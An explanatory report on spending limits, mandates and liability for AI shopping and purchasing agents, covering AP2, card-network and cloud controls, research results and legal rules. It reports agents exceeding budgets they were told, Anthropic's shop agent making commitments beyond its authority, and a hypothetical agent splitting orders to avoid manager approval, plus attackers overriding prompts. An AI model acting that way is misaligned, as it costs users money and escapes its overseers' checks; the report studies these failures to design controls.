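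The procedure is shorter when the user is present. The agent assembles the order, the trusted surface shows the final items and the total, and the user approves the closed mandates directly. The agent doesn't need an open mandate because it has no discretion left to limit. This is much like the approval step in ChatGPT Wallet. AP2's designers accept that an ordinary checkout page can often serve the same purpose.

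If a purchase begins without the user and the shop or credential provider cannot tell whether the order meets a limit, it can send back an error, and the user can then approve the final order themselves. Software must treat a limit as unmet if it does not recognise that kind of limit, so an outdated shop system cannot skip the user's newest restriction.

### What the limits can and cannot express

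AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the amount of each payment, the total budget, the payee, the payment method, the frequency and the date. The budget caps the sum of all payments, so an agent cannot get around the limit on each one by placing several orders. A mandate is only a signed document, so somebody has to keep the running total.

An agent might also reuse a mandate. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* bars an agent from splitting the user's list of items across several orders, and from using the same open mandate to buy a second pair of trainers once it has bought the first. But enforcement of this rule depends mainly on the agent's provider, whose fixed software should refuse to sign another order unless a receipt shows that the first one failed. Credential providers and card networks may also reject duplicates, but AP2 does not require them to. AP2 therefore guards less firmly against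 two purchases of $199 than against one of $219.

The Checkout Mandate limits items by product number and quantity. For the council's toner, the agent would have had to list the usual cartridges and any substitutes the office manager would accept. The supplier's software would have rejected the premium cartridges because their product number was not listed, and the credential provider would have rejected $640 because it was more than $500.

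AP2 would have helped Wagman's family less with their holiday. It has a built-in limit for the date of payment, but none for the date of travel, "nothing nonrefundable" or "close to the beach". Developers can add new limits if they specify how software should test them. A rule about refunds seems feasible, because the shop's signed checkout can include its return policy. A rule about the beach would need a distance in kilometres, and the family would have to think of the rule before the agent booked.

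The September 2025 version of AP2 left more room for such preferences. For purchases in the user's absence, it proposed an Intent Mandate, which could include refund conditions and the agent's description of the request in ordinary language. A Cart Mandate recorded the user's approval of a final order. The Payment Mandate mainly informed the card network that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present. In one example, a user wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000, as close to the stage as possible. A seller with three suitable seating options could ask the user to choose or sell the cheapest tickets that met the description. The current version relies more on limits that software can check without interpreting ordinary language.

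Keeping the two mandates separate also helps the user bargain. The shop receives the Checkout Mandate, while the $200 ceiling is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies. The agent must show each company only the limits that company needs to check, so the shop normally does not learn how much the user was willing to pay. It might learn this if it processes its own payments, since AP2 lets one company perform several roles. A hidden ceiling still has the legal drawback that the shop gets no warning when the agent exceeds it.

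### Evidence without a rule on who pays

AP2's designers leave liability to the payment networks and aim to supply evidence. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests that a card network could compare the signed Checkout Mandate with the details of a disputed purchase.

The September 2025 specification went a little further. Under its principles, accountability should stay close to existing rules, follow the signed evidence, and in the vast majority of cases fall on a user, a merchant or a card issuer. The AI agent would be accountable only if one of its crucial decisions was wrong. But an AI agent cannot pay, and the parties listed do not include the agent's provider.

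The same version of AP2 has a table of common disputes, which the designers introduce as an outline of how liability could be allocated. In fact the table lists the evidence for each dispute and does not name anyone who should pay:

- If the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the order, the signed Cart Mandate shows that the user approved the mistake.
- If the agent breaks the signed limits on its own, a comparison of the Intent Mandate with the order shows the discrepancy.
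- If a user makes a purchase and later calls it fraud to get a refund, the user's signature contradicts the claim.
- If the shop never delivers, it has no proof of delivery to set against the mandate and the payment record.
- If a thief takes over the user's account, investigators have to examine how someone logged in and signed.
- If an attacker alters the order on its way, the signatures no longer match.

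The designers call the table a helpful guide and not a binding contract, because each network sets its own liability rules.

The user approved the blue shoes, so that loss probably falls on the user. Responsibility for the unapproved purchase is harder to assign, because the evidence shows that something went wrong but not who was at fault. The shop accepted the order, the payment companies let the money through, and the provider's agent made the original mistake.

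Under the current version, the checks should stop many purchases of this kind before anyone pays. Many of the remaining disputes will be about orders that were within the signed limits but that the user did not want, as with the holiday. In those disputes the mandate is evidence for the seller, so a system that is good at blocking overspending may also make users' other complaints harder to win.

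Errors can also arise before anyone signs, because the agent drafts the limits and the user may approve a poor summary of their request without noticing. Luitel wants the provider to keep the original request as well, so that investigators can compare it with the approved limits. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid signature can show that a payment was within the approved range, but not that it belongs to the user's current plan.

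The value of the signature depends on who controls the key. Under AP2, the user can hold a credential from an independent issuer, or the agent's provider can sign on the user's behalf after getting the user's consent. The second option is simpler, and the sample purchase uses it. A shop that trusts the provider can rely on such a mandate, but if the user and the provider disagree about what the user approved, the provider's signature does not prove much.

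Luitel mainly criticizes AP2 for showing how evidence could pass between companies without specifying who bears the loss, how long each company must keep the evidence, or how anyone can retrieve it later. Omitting liability is defensible, since a technical specification cannot change Regulation E or a card network's contracts. The lack of a retention period is harder to defend, because a consumer who disputes a charge after two months needs the shop or the provider to have kept the records.

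### Limits in card networks, tokens and cloud services

AP2 works only where shops and payment companies have adopted it, but a card network can enforce a limit even at a shop that hasn't. Visa says its programme for AI agents, Intelligent Commerce, combines controls in the network with purchase instructions that the consumer approves. Visa issues a token for a particular agent, and the user confirms the instruction with a passkey, a sign-in method stored on the user's device. According to Visa's developer pages, the agent can then enter the payment details in a shop's ordinary guest checkout. VentureBeat's *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce platform letting AI agents swipe your card* reported that Visa receives signals about each transaction in real time, which let it enforce the controls and help with disputes. Mastercard has a similar programme called Agent Pay.

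The *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* from Cybersource, a payment company owned by Visa, gives examples of what customers might ask an agent to buy. One customer wants everything on a list of school supplies for less than $100. Another wants men's black running shoes in size 10.5, with positive reviews and a limit of $150. A card network can check the price against the $150 limit using only the payment request, but it cannot check the size or the reviews unless someone sends it more information than an ordinary card payment contains. The guide also says that Intelligent Commerce verifies that the agent is following the customer's intent, which is much more than a spending cap can do.

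OpenAI and Stripe share a standard for checkout by agents, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Their consumer wallets, ChatGPT Wallet and Link, can put the agent's limit in the payment token, so the shop receives a card payment and has no instructions to interpret. These tokens suit a single known order better than a standing instruction to reorder toner every month, because someone has to approve each new token.

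AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sets limits on each session rather than each purchase. Its AgentCore Payments service lets an agent pay for online resources as it works, using a wallet from Coinbase or Stripe. When a website requires payment, AgentCore signs in to the wallet and pays in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, according to TechInformed's *AWS lets AI agents pay through Stripe and Coinbase*. In an example from AWS, the developer opens a 60-minute session with a $100 spending limit. Sessions can last from 15 minutes to eight hours, according to AWS's *create_payment_session*.

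According to NCFA, a Canadian fintech association, AWS's infrastructure, rather than the agent, rejects any payment that would exceed the spending limit. An attacker who tricks the model into trying to spend $500 should therefore get no more than the $100 limit. But neither the limit nor the expiry time restricts what the agent buys, so it could spend the whole $100 on worthless data. The limit also applies to only one session. An agent could spend $1,000 across ten sessions, so it matters who can open them. Developers can have AWS open sessions automatically with a default limit, which is convenient but makes it more important to control how often this happens.

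| Design | What it limits | Who enforces the limit | What the seller sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Items, shops, amounts, budget and dates | The shop checks the items; payment companies check the payment | The Checkout Mandate, but normally not the price ceiling |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Spending under an instruction the user approved | Visa's network | Card details issued for the agent |
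| ChatGPT Wallet | One order the user approved | The wallet | A stand-in card number |
| AWS AgentCore Payments | Total spending and time per session | AWS's infrastructure | A stablecoin payment |

### When a payment goes to a person

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose a system that would also record whether an employee who signs a mandate for an employer had the authority to do so. They are executives of ChainIT, which is promoting the design, and their example uses an invented company, so it shows how the system is meant to work but not how well it works.

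Acme authorises its finance director, Jane, to approve payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver for anything above $25,000. She may delegate a much smaller authority to an AI purchasing agent. The agent can pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month, in US dollars, and cannot pass this authority on. It may prepare larger payments for people to approve but may not make them itself.

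A $3,800 invoice from an established vendor needs no human involvement. The system calculates a hash of the exact payment details, reserves $3,800 of the monthly budget and issues an authorisation that works once, for that payment only. Before sending the money, the payment software recalculates the hash to check that nothing has changed. The agent only proposes the payment and never has unrestricted access to Acme's bank account.

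Later in the month, the agent proposes two $4,000 payments at the same time, with only $5,000 of the budget left. Each is below the per-payment limit and would fit the remaining budget on its own. If the software checked both before recording either, both would pass and the month's total would reach $28,000. The system avoids this by reserving money for one request at a time. After the first reservation, only $1,000 is left, so the second payment fails.

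The agent then prepares a $50,000 payment to a new vendor. The payment exceeds the agent's limit and the vendor is not on its list, so the system sends the payment to Jane for approval. The system also sends it to a second approver because it is above $25,000. Both have to approve the same hash. If a fraudster changes the vendor's bank details after the first approval, the hash changes and the approvals have to start again. Approving this payment does not raise the agent's own limits, which are still $5,000 and $25,000. Even a routine payment goes to review if the vendor's name might match one on a sanctions list.

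People are involved only at the limits of the agent's authority. Blackburn and colleagues accept that even there, a properly authorised approver can believe a false invoice.

Acme's record lets a bank check Jane's authority as well as the agent's. In the toner example, a mandate signed by the office manager would prove what the manager wanted, but not that the council had allowed the manager to delegate purchases.

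*AESP* (Wang, 2026) presents a similar system for cryptocurrency payments. It applies eight fixed checks, including a limit per payment, a budget, a list of permitted recipients and a review of the first payment to anyone new. A payment that fails any check is referred to the user. The software examines the payment and ignores the agent's description of it. Wang warns that the checks offer no protection if the agent can reach the signing software by another route. The other designs have the same weakness, since a limit on one wallet does not restrict what the agent can charge to the user's card if it also has the card number.

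### Passing authority to other agents

An agent may hand parts of a task to other agents. Suppose a user gives an agent $10,000 to organise a conference, and it assigns the hotel, catering and printing to three sub-agents. If each sub-agent has a $10,000 limit, together they can spend $30,000 without any of them exceeding its own limit.

To prevent this, each agent must receive only part of the authority and budget of the agent above it. The lead agent might allocate $6,000 to hotel, $3,000 to catering and $500 to printing, which leaves $500 for its own purchases. If the hotel agent hires another agent to arrange airport transfers, the money must come out of the $6,000. Alternatively, all the agents could share one budget with a single running total and reservations like those at Acme. Money not spent on catering would then remain available for the hotel, but every payment would have to be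 checked against that total.

The other limits should narrow in the same way. A sub-agent should not be able to buy from a shop that the lead agent was barred from using, or keep its permission longer than the lead agent does. If the user withdraws the lead agent's permission, the sub-agents should lose theirs too. Luitel adds that every agent should use the same reference number for the task, so that investigators can trace a payment back to the user's request.

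The purpose of a task is harder to pass on. The hotel agent may be told to book 40 rooms for $6,000, but not that one guest uses a wheelchair. It can then follow the instruction exactly and still book a hotel without an accessible room.

Payment systems differ on whether an agent may delegate its authority to another agent. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation, although its designers think the protocol could support it. An open mandate names one agent's key, so another agent cannot simply take over the mandate. Wang's system allows up to five levels of delegation, while Acme forbids it. A ban is the easiest rule to enforce and is close to agency law's rule on subagents, but it prevents useful delegation, such as having a specialist agent book flights.

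### What NIST has begun

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper on these problems in February 2026. According to Luitel, NIST asks in the paper how an agent can prove its authority, how to connect that authority to a person, and how the agent can produce records that others can verify. NIST was still reviewing comments on the draft in August.

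NIST proposes to start with agents inside organisations, which have more control over their agents and the systems those agents use. Its first project would exclude agents that come from untrusted outside sources, though NIST may consider consumers' agents later. An employer with a purchasing agent like Acme's could benefit early. The person with the unwanted shirt would have to wait, because that purchase involved a provider, a shop and a payment service that each kept separate records.

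The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user authorized an agent and for keeping auditable records of what the agent did. But Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence from the user's request to the outcome across all the companies involved. Each company could keep excellent records of the shirt but be unable to match them with the other companies' records.

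## How well do AI agents and their spending limits hold up in practice?

A user can write a spending limit into an AI agent's instructions, have separate software check each payment, or ask a person to approve purchases. Instructions are the easiest to write, but they restrain the agent only if its model follows them. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, argues that a rule in a prompt is not equivalent to one that software outside the model enforces, because a model can ignore its prompt and an attacker can override it. This difference matters more if models often ignore budgets.

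### Agents that are only told their budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate the prices of 50 products, which were vehicles, electronic devices and real estate. The buyer's instructions included a budget and an order to reject any deal above it. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five budgets per product, for a total of 20,250 negotiations if every pairing ran in full. The budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's estimated cost. At the lowest budget, the buyer would usually have to walk away.

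| Buyer's model | Rate of deals above budget |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% |
| o3 | 2.73% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% |

All the violations occurred when the budget was below the retail price, so the rates for those budgets were higher than these averages. The best negotiator, o3, exceeded its budget about five times as often as DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate, but it also closed relatively few deals, which may partly explain the result. At a rate of 2%, an agent that made 1,000 purchases a year would exceed its limit about 20 times.

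The budget also affected the price. Four of the nine models sometimes paid more than the retail price when their budgets were high, often after revealing their budget to the seller. Buyers with low budgets got larger discounts, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to harder bargaining. But part of the difference arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can stay within it only by getting a discount.

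These are simulated negotiations from 2025, and another AI model judged when the two sides had reached a deal. All nine models tested are now well behind the best available. Newer models may follow budgets more reliably, but the improvement from older to newer models in the experiment was too uneven to assume this.

Models may be worse at following limits that are less precise than a sum of money. In early 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The agent's instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero and told it not to order far more than its vending machine could hold. The agent bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than they had cost, which caused the shop's steepest loss. It also gave so many discounts that an employee questioned the policy.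 The agent then announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

The shop did better in a second phase, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent had better tools, including a record of what it had paid for its stock, and new instructions made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic considered these procedures among the most effective changes. Because the models, tools and instructions all changed, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

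### Wasting money within the limit

More recent models have also handled real money. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs, the company that helped Anthropic with the shop, launched 15 online businesses, each with $1,000 and a debit card. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five of them for 77 hours without human help. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that every business lost money, from $18 to $503 each and $2,742 in total. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but sold nothing.

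The test measured profit rather than obedience to a limit, so its results are not comparable with the violation rates from 2025. The losses were small partly because an agent with $1,000 cannot easily lose $80,000. The small balance did not make the agents spend their money well.

Andon Labs also has an AI agent managing a café in Stockholm. In its first week of ordering, the agent bought 120 eggs, although the café has no stove, according to the company's account in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. A payment system probably wouldn't have stopped either order, since cafés regularly buy eggs and tomatoes.

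Agents can also overpay without reaching their limit. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built by Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find the lowest price from a business that met all of the customer's requirements. The models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave businesses 10 to 30 times more advantage than offering better quality.

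When the agents searching for restaurants saw 100 results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier. A price cap would not have solved the problem, because an agent with a $30 cap on a meal can still accept the first offer at $28 when another restaurant would have charged $19.

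Users may not notice when their agents overpay. In December 2025 Anthropic gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each and let Claude agents trade their belongings for them. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, an average of about $22 each. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that buyers represented by the larger Opus model paid $2.45 less per item than those represented by the smaller Haiku model. That is about a tenth of the average price, but participants did not clearly notice the disadvantage of having the weaker model.

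Sellers and customers can also manipulate agents into bad deals. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal staff talked Anthropic's shop agent into giving away all its stock.

### Promises that no payment system sees

Payment-checking software acts only when an agent tries to pay. In the second phase of Anthropic's experiment, the shop agent could not pay suppliers itself and had to ask a person to make each purchase, but it could still make promises.

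An employee asked the agent for a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price. A second AI agent, which Anthropic had appointed as the shop's manager, approved the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, or $260. If the market price rose, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it fell, the customer would pay the shop. At a market price of $1.65, the shop would have owed $400, more than the contract's stated value. As with Hammersmith's interest rate swaps, the stated value did not show how much the shop could lose. The plan ended only because another employee knew that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

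On another occasion the agent tried to recruit an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. A cap of $5 per payment would not have prevented the offer, because the agent had not yet tried to pay. If an outsider could reasonably believe that an agent had authority to make such promises, the user might be bound by them before there was any payment for the software to check.

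### Five orders of $4,900

Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $5,000 per order and $25,000 per month, and a manager must approve anything larger. The agent needs equipment that costs $24,500. A single order would go to the manager, but if the agent splits the purchase into five orders of $4,900, each order and the monthly total stay under their limits. The software lets all five through, and the manager never sees the purchase.

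Both caps worked as designed. The monthly cap limited how much the company could lose, but the order cap was meant to make somebody look at large purchases, and nobody did. The agent may have learned that small orders go through faster, or the supplier may have offered the equipment in five parts, so the split doesn't prove that the agent was trying to avoid scrutiny.

*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between AI agents, describes this as a general weakness of rules that check one payment at a time. Payments that are each valid can together exceed what the user intended through repetition, splitting or timing. For example, an agent with a $25,000 monthly cap could spend $25,000 on the last day of March and the same amount again on the first day of April. Several agents could also divide a purchase so that each stays within its own limit. The survey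 reviews how systems work and does not measure how often any of this happens.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that systems consider an agent's past behaviour, including how much it has spent, how often and with whom. The company could add up all orders to the same supplier over 30 days and require approval once the total passes $5,000. The first order for $4,900 would then go through, but the second would bring the total to $9,800, so it would go to the manager.

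Under that rule, if the company also spends $4,900 a week on food for its canteen, the manager will have to approve a routine delivery almost every week. An agent could also avoid the rule by using five suppliers, and a rule broad enough to catch that would interrupt even more ordinary purchases. The company can make exceptions for regular suppliers, but the agent could then spend with those suppliers without review.

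### Two orders at the same time

If an agent has $6,000 left in its budget and sends two $4,000 orders at once, both can pass unless the software reserves the money for the first before checking the second. ChainIT's design for the fictional company Acme includes this step.

A system that adds up spending only afterwards will also react too late. *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) describes tests in which a one-cent ceiling stopped AI agents only after their estimated (not billed) usage costs had reached about 40 and 48 cents. The agents exceeded the ceiling because the system had reserved nothing in advance.

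It can also be hard to know when to release reserved money. Suppose the payment company does not reply after the first $4,000 order. The payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. If the software releases the reservation and the agent orders from another supplier, both payments could still complete, totaling $8,000. Keeping the reservation prevents this, but then an urgent $3,000 order has to wait, even though the first payment may have failed.

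*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which a payment service can be sure of the answer. The service records every payment before giving anyone the power to make it. To close its books, it stops accepting new payments, then waits until each recorded one has either gone through or become permanently impossible. Switching off the agent is not enough, because a request it has already sent may still be waiting at the payment company.

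Nandi and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that no further payment can happen once these conditions hold. If the payment company also reports truthfully, the service can then determine exactly which payments went through. They tested a working version on 864 sequences of events, such as lost replies and interrupted requests. It settled 768 of them and correctly left 96 open because a payment could still have gone through. Tests with several programs running at once revealed a bug in which an old status report that arrived after a newer one was mistaken for a contradiction. After they fixed it, 96 such tests produced no false conflicts.

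The evidence for the part that reserves budgets is weaker. For example, if an agent claims $300 of a $500 travel budget and the user then withdraws the agent's allowance, the system keeps the $300 reserved because the agent may already have spent it. If no agent has claimed the allowance, the system releases it. Nandi and colleagues tested these rules, but their proof does not cover them. The proof also leaves out refunds and payments that a company collects in parts. The system cannot yet return unused money from a claimed allowance automatically.

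The tests used simple scripted programs and a simulated payment company, so they do not show how the system would perform with AI agents or a real bank. The guarantee also fails if anyone can pay by another route. In one simulation, the service's records were the same whether the payment company had collected 200 cents or 300, because the extra payment had bypassed the service.

### The right amount to the wrong person

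Budgets also do not stop an agent from paying the wrong person. *ActWithin*, a paper by Zheng and colleagues, examines what can go wrong when a user approves a batch of payments and allows a few last-minute changes. It assumes that an attacker controls the agent and can make any payment the user's approval permits.

In a version of their example, a company must make one payment of $12,000 and three of $4,000. Before leaving the agent to work, the finance manager approves an alternative recipient for each payment but allows only one substitution. The company later decides to change the recipient of the $12,000 payment. The payments fall due before news of this decision can reach the payment service.

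The service could limit the total that goes to alternative recipients. The limit would have to be at least $12,000 so that the agent could redirect the largest payment. But an attacker could then send that $12,000 payment to the original recipient, who should no longer receive it, and all three $4,000 payments to alternative recipients. All $24,000 would go to the wrong people, and the agent would stay within the limit because it redirected only $12,000.

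A limit on the number of substitutions works better here. If the service allows only one, the attacker can still send the $12,000 to the original recipient and redirect one $4,000 payment, but the other two payments must go to the right people. The worst possible error falls from $24,000 to $16,000. No automatic rule can reduce it further without blocking something the manager approved. Redirecting only one $4,000 payment is an approved plan, and the service has no information about which plan is current.

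Zheng and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, this kind of limit gives the lowest possible worst-case error for such batches. They compared it with the tightest workable limit on the amount, using batches of 16 to 64 payments in which the agent could change a quarter of the recipients. Its worst-case error was 16% to 17% lower with one set of simulated amounts and 10% to 13% lower with another, but only 2.7% lower when they kept the second set's original payment sequences. It was no lower when all the payments were equal or when the agent could change at least half of them.

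The study also ran one batch of eight payments on a local copy of existing cryptocurrency wallet software. The limit on substitutions let all 37 approved plans go ahead and reduced the worst-case error by 13.7%. The study used test money, did not connect the system to AP2 and did not estimate how often attackers take over payment agents. Its figures measure money sent to the wrong people, some of which the company might recover.

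In Zheng and colleagues' model, the error falls to zero if the service can check which plan is current before paying. A company should therefore delay a changed payment when it can, and rely on a limit on substitutions only for payments that cannot wait. Delays between changing a payment and stopping the old one cause losses without AI too. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of the City University of New York, which paid $544 twice because someone cashed the original cheque before the university had stopped it. The university never recovered the money.

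### When the limit is someone's approval

Requiring approval for purchases can catch mistakes that a spending limit cannot, such as ordering eggs for a café without a stove. But it works only if the approver looks at the request and is willing to refuse it.

In Anthropic's shop, an AI manager had to approve the shop agent's financial decisions, partly to make the agent less generous. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but the manager also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the amount of store credit, so the control mostly changed how the shop gave money away. The manager rejected more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thought the shop may have started making money in spite of the manager.

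The manager and the shop agent ran on the same model, and Anthropic observed that they shared many weaknesses. That explains why both favored the onion contract. The employee who stopped it knew something neither agent had considered. A company that uses a second AI agent to approve purchases should therefore at least run that agent on a different model and give it information the first agent lacks.

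The figures from the shop do not show how often people approve purchases without reading them. A high approval rate would not prove carelessness, since most of an agent's requests may be sensible. The number of requests probably matters, because reviewing 200 orders a month at two minutes each takes almost seven hours. Raising the threshold for approval saves time but makes it easier to avoid approval by splitting a large order into smaller ones. A company could check whether its approvers are paying attention by occasionally sending them a purchase they should reject.

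## How should limits and liability for AI agents be set, given what happened to ultra vires?

An objects clause limited the powers of the company itself, whereas a spending limit restricts only the AI agent, and its user could lawfully make the same purchase in person. The main reason for treating an over-limit order as void therefore doesn't apply. Ashbury's shareholders could not have saved the Belgian railway contract even by a unanimous vote, but a user whose agent spends $900 against a $500 limit can approve the purchase afterwards, and could have raised the limit beforehand.

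Constructive notice also fits AI agents badly. It treated outsiders as knowing the contents of a document they could have read, but a seller usually cannot see the spending limit a user has set. Objects clauses were also supposed to protect shareholders and creditors who took no part in running the company, whereas a consumer's spending limit protects the person who chose the agent and set the limit.

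The rule that replaced ultra vires binds the company to the contract but lets it claim its loss from the directors. The law cannot simply copy this rule for AI agents, because an agent has no money. The rule would protect sellers but leave the user with a worthless claim, unless someone else, such as the provider or an insurer, were liable in the directors' place.

The history is more useful as evidence of how people respond to limits. Lawyers drafted objects clauses so wide that they excluded almost nothing. Pullman argued that its lease was void only when it wanted to stop paying the rent. Judges disagreed about what a stated purpose covered, and a coke merchant could not afford to find out. These problems could recur under any rule that makes one business's contract depend on limits in another's records, because they did not arise from the limits being about capacity.

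### A $40,000 order for servers

Suppose a company lets its AI purchasing agent buy office supplies for up to $5,000 an order. The agent misreads a request from the IT department and orders $40,000 of servers from a dealer, who doesn't know about the limit and ships them on 30 days' credit. The finance department finds out when the invoice arrives. Whoever ends up with the servers can resell them for $32,000, so someone will lose $8,000.

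| Rule | Must the company pay $40,000? | Who loses the $8,000? |
|---|---|---|
| The limit makes the deal void | No | The dealer |
| The law treats the dealer as knowing a published limit | No, unless the company ratifies | The dealer |
| The limit binds only insiders | Yes | The company, unless it can recover from the provider or an employee |
| Apparent authority decides | Yes, if the company gave the dealer good reason to trust the order | The company or the dealer, depending on their past dealings |

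If the deal were void, the company could not insist on keeping the servers even if its IT department wanted them. If a shortage pushed the price up to $50,000 before delivery, the dealer could sell them to someone else. After losing $8,000, the dealer would probably refuse large orders from AI agents and deal only with human buyers. The company would have little reason to improve its controls, because the dealer paid for the mistake.

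A published limit that binds the dealer favors the company more, because the company can still ratify the purchase. It can keep the servers if their price has risen and return them if it has fallen. American law lets the dealer end this choice by withdrawing before the company ratifies, but a dealer will do so only after discovering the problem. Next time, the dealer would look up the limit before shipping. Whether that is reasonable to expect depends on how much the search costs and how clear the answer is.

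If the limit binds only insiders, the company that wrote it has a reason to change its practices, but the dealer does not. The company could have its accounting software reject orders above $5,000, or bargain with the provider for a higher liability cap. However, this rule also protects a dealer who noticed something odd and shipped anyway, unless the law makes an exception for bad faith.

Apparent authority takes into account what the dealer knew. If the dealer has filled similar orders from the same account and the company has always paid, the company owes the money. If this is the first order from an account that gave only the company's name and address, the dealer may lose. The dealer would then learn to confirm large first orders, and the company would learn to tell its regular suppliers about the limit, neither of which takes much effort. The drawback is that the answer depends on evidence,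 and it would make no sense for either business to spend $30,000 on lawyers in a dispute over $8,000.

The company can also lose its defence after the servers arrive. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) notes that accepting the benefits of an unauthorised purchase can ratify it. If a manager with power to buy servers sees the price and has them installed, the company owes $40,000 under every rule except the first.

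UNCITRAL's model law would be clearer for the dealer than apparent authority is. Under it, an unexpected outcome does not by itself release the company, and a server dealer has no reason to think a $40,000 order is a mistake, so the company would have to pay.

Businesses that trade regularly could choose a different rule by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft wording, which the European Law Institute has not adopted. It gives three possible definitions of an "unexpected outcome": an action outside the parameters written into the contract, an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected, or a departure from the parameters that the user set in the software. The parties can then specify in the contract who bears the risk of such outcomes.

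The dealer could safely accept a $5,000 ceiling written into the contract. Accepting whatever the company sets in its software is riskier, because the dealer may never see the settings. The draft also requires each business to promise that its settings match the contract. If the company agreed to a $5,000 ceiling and nobody entered it in the software, the company would be in breach. These terms suit a company and its main suppliers, but they are too much trouble for a single purchase.

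### Should sellers have to check?

Checking a company's objects clause could cost a supplier more than the sale was worth, but a computer can compare a $40,000 order with an agent's $5,000 limit in a fraction of a second. The old objection to making outsiders check is therefore much weaker for limits on how much an agent can spend.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses this change to make the best case for limits that bind sellers. It proposes a public register of companies run by AI agents, which would record what each agent may do. An entry could let an agent buy one class of goods but not another, cap what it may commit the company to at $10,000, and set a date when its authority ends. The agent would sign each order with a digital key, and the seller's software would check the order against the register in roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. An order above the limit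 would fail, much as a card payment over its limit does. The seller would no longer have to guess what a board decided or what a manager told the agent in private.

Arbel and colleagues would also make checking compulsory. A business that failed to check an AI agent's credentials could become jointly liable for the consequences. They doubt that sellers would check enough without such a duty, because some would prefer not to know. In the server example, a dealer who looks up the limit loses a $40,000 sale, while one who does not look can still argue that the agent appeared to have authority. American courts generally do not require outsiders to ask about an agent's authority unless something should have made them suspicious, and Arbel and colleagues cite a 2011 decision to that effect. That rule made sense when asking was slow, but it rewards sellers for staying ignorant when asking takes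 almost no effort.

This argument works best for a ceiling on each order. A seller cannot check a monthly budget by itself, because it does not see what the agent has bought elsewhere, and any total it receives can be out of date within seconds. Blackburn and colleagues deal with this by checking that the authority is still current each time someone relies on it, so the seller depends on a service it does not control.

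Limits of purpose are harder still. A limit of "office supplies" probably excludes servers and includes a printer, but a laptop or a $900 chair could fall either way. Judges had the same trouble with objects clauses, and putting the words in a database does not make them clearer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that attaches signed legal instruments to registered AI agents and evaluates them when the agent acts. Some clauses are deterministic, so the same facts always give the same result, while others need semantic evaluation, which means software must interpret the wording. Two AI models may interpret "office supplies" differently, and a seller benefits if its model chooses the reading that allows the sale. The paper lists drafting among the limits of its design.

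Even a successful check shows only that the agent was allowed to make the payment. In an example in *RAILS* (2026), a Mastercard credential lists approved shops and sets a $60 limit, and the agent's purchase meets both conditions. The agent could still have bought the wrong goods, and its own records should not be used to settle whether it did.

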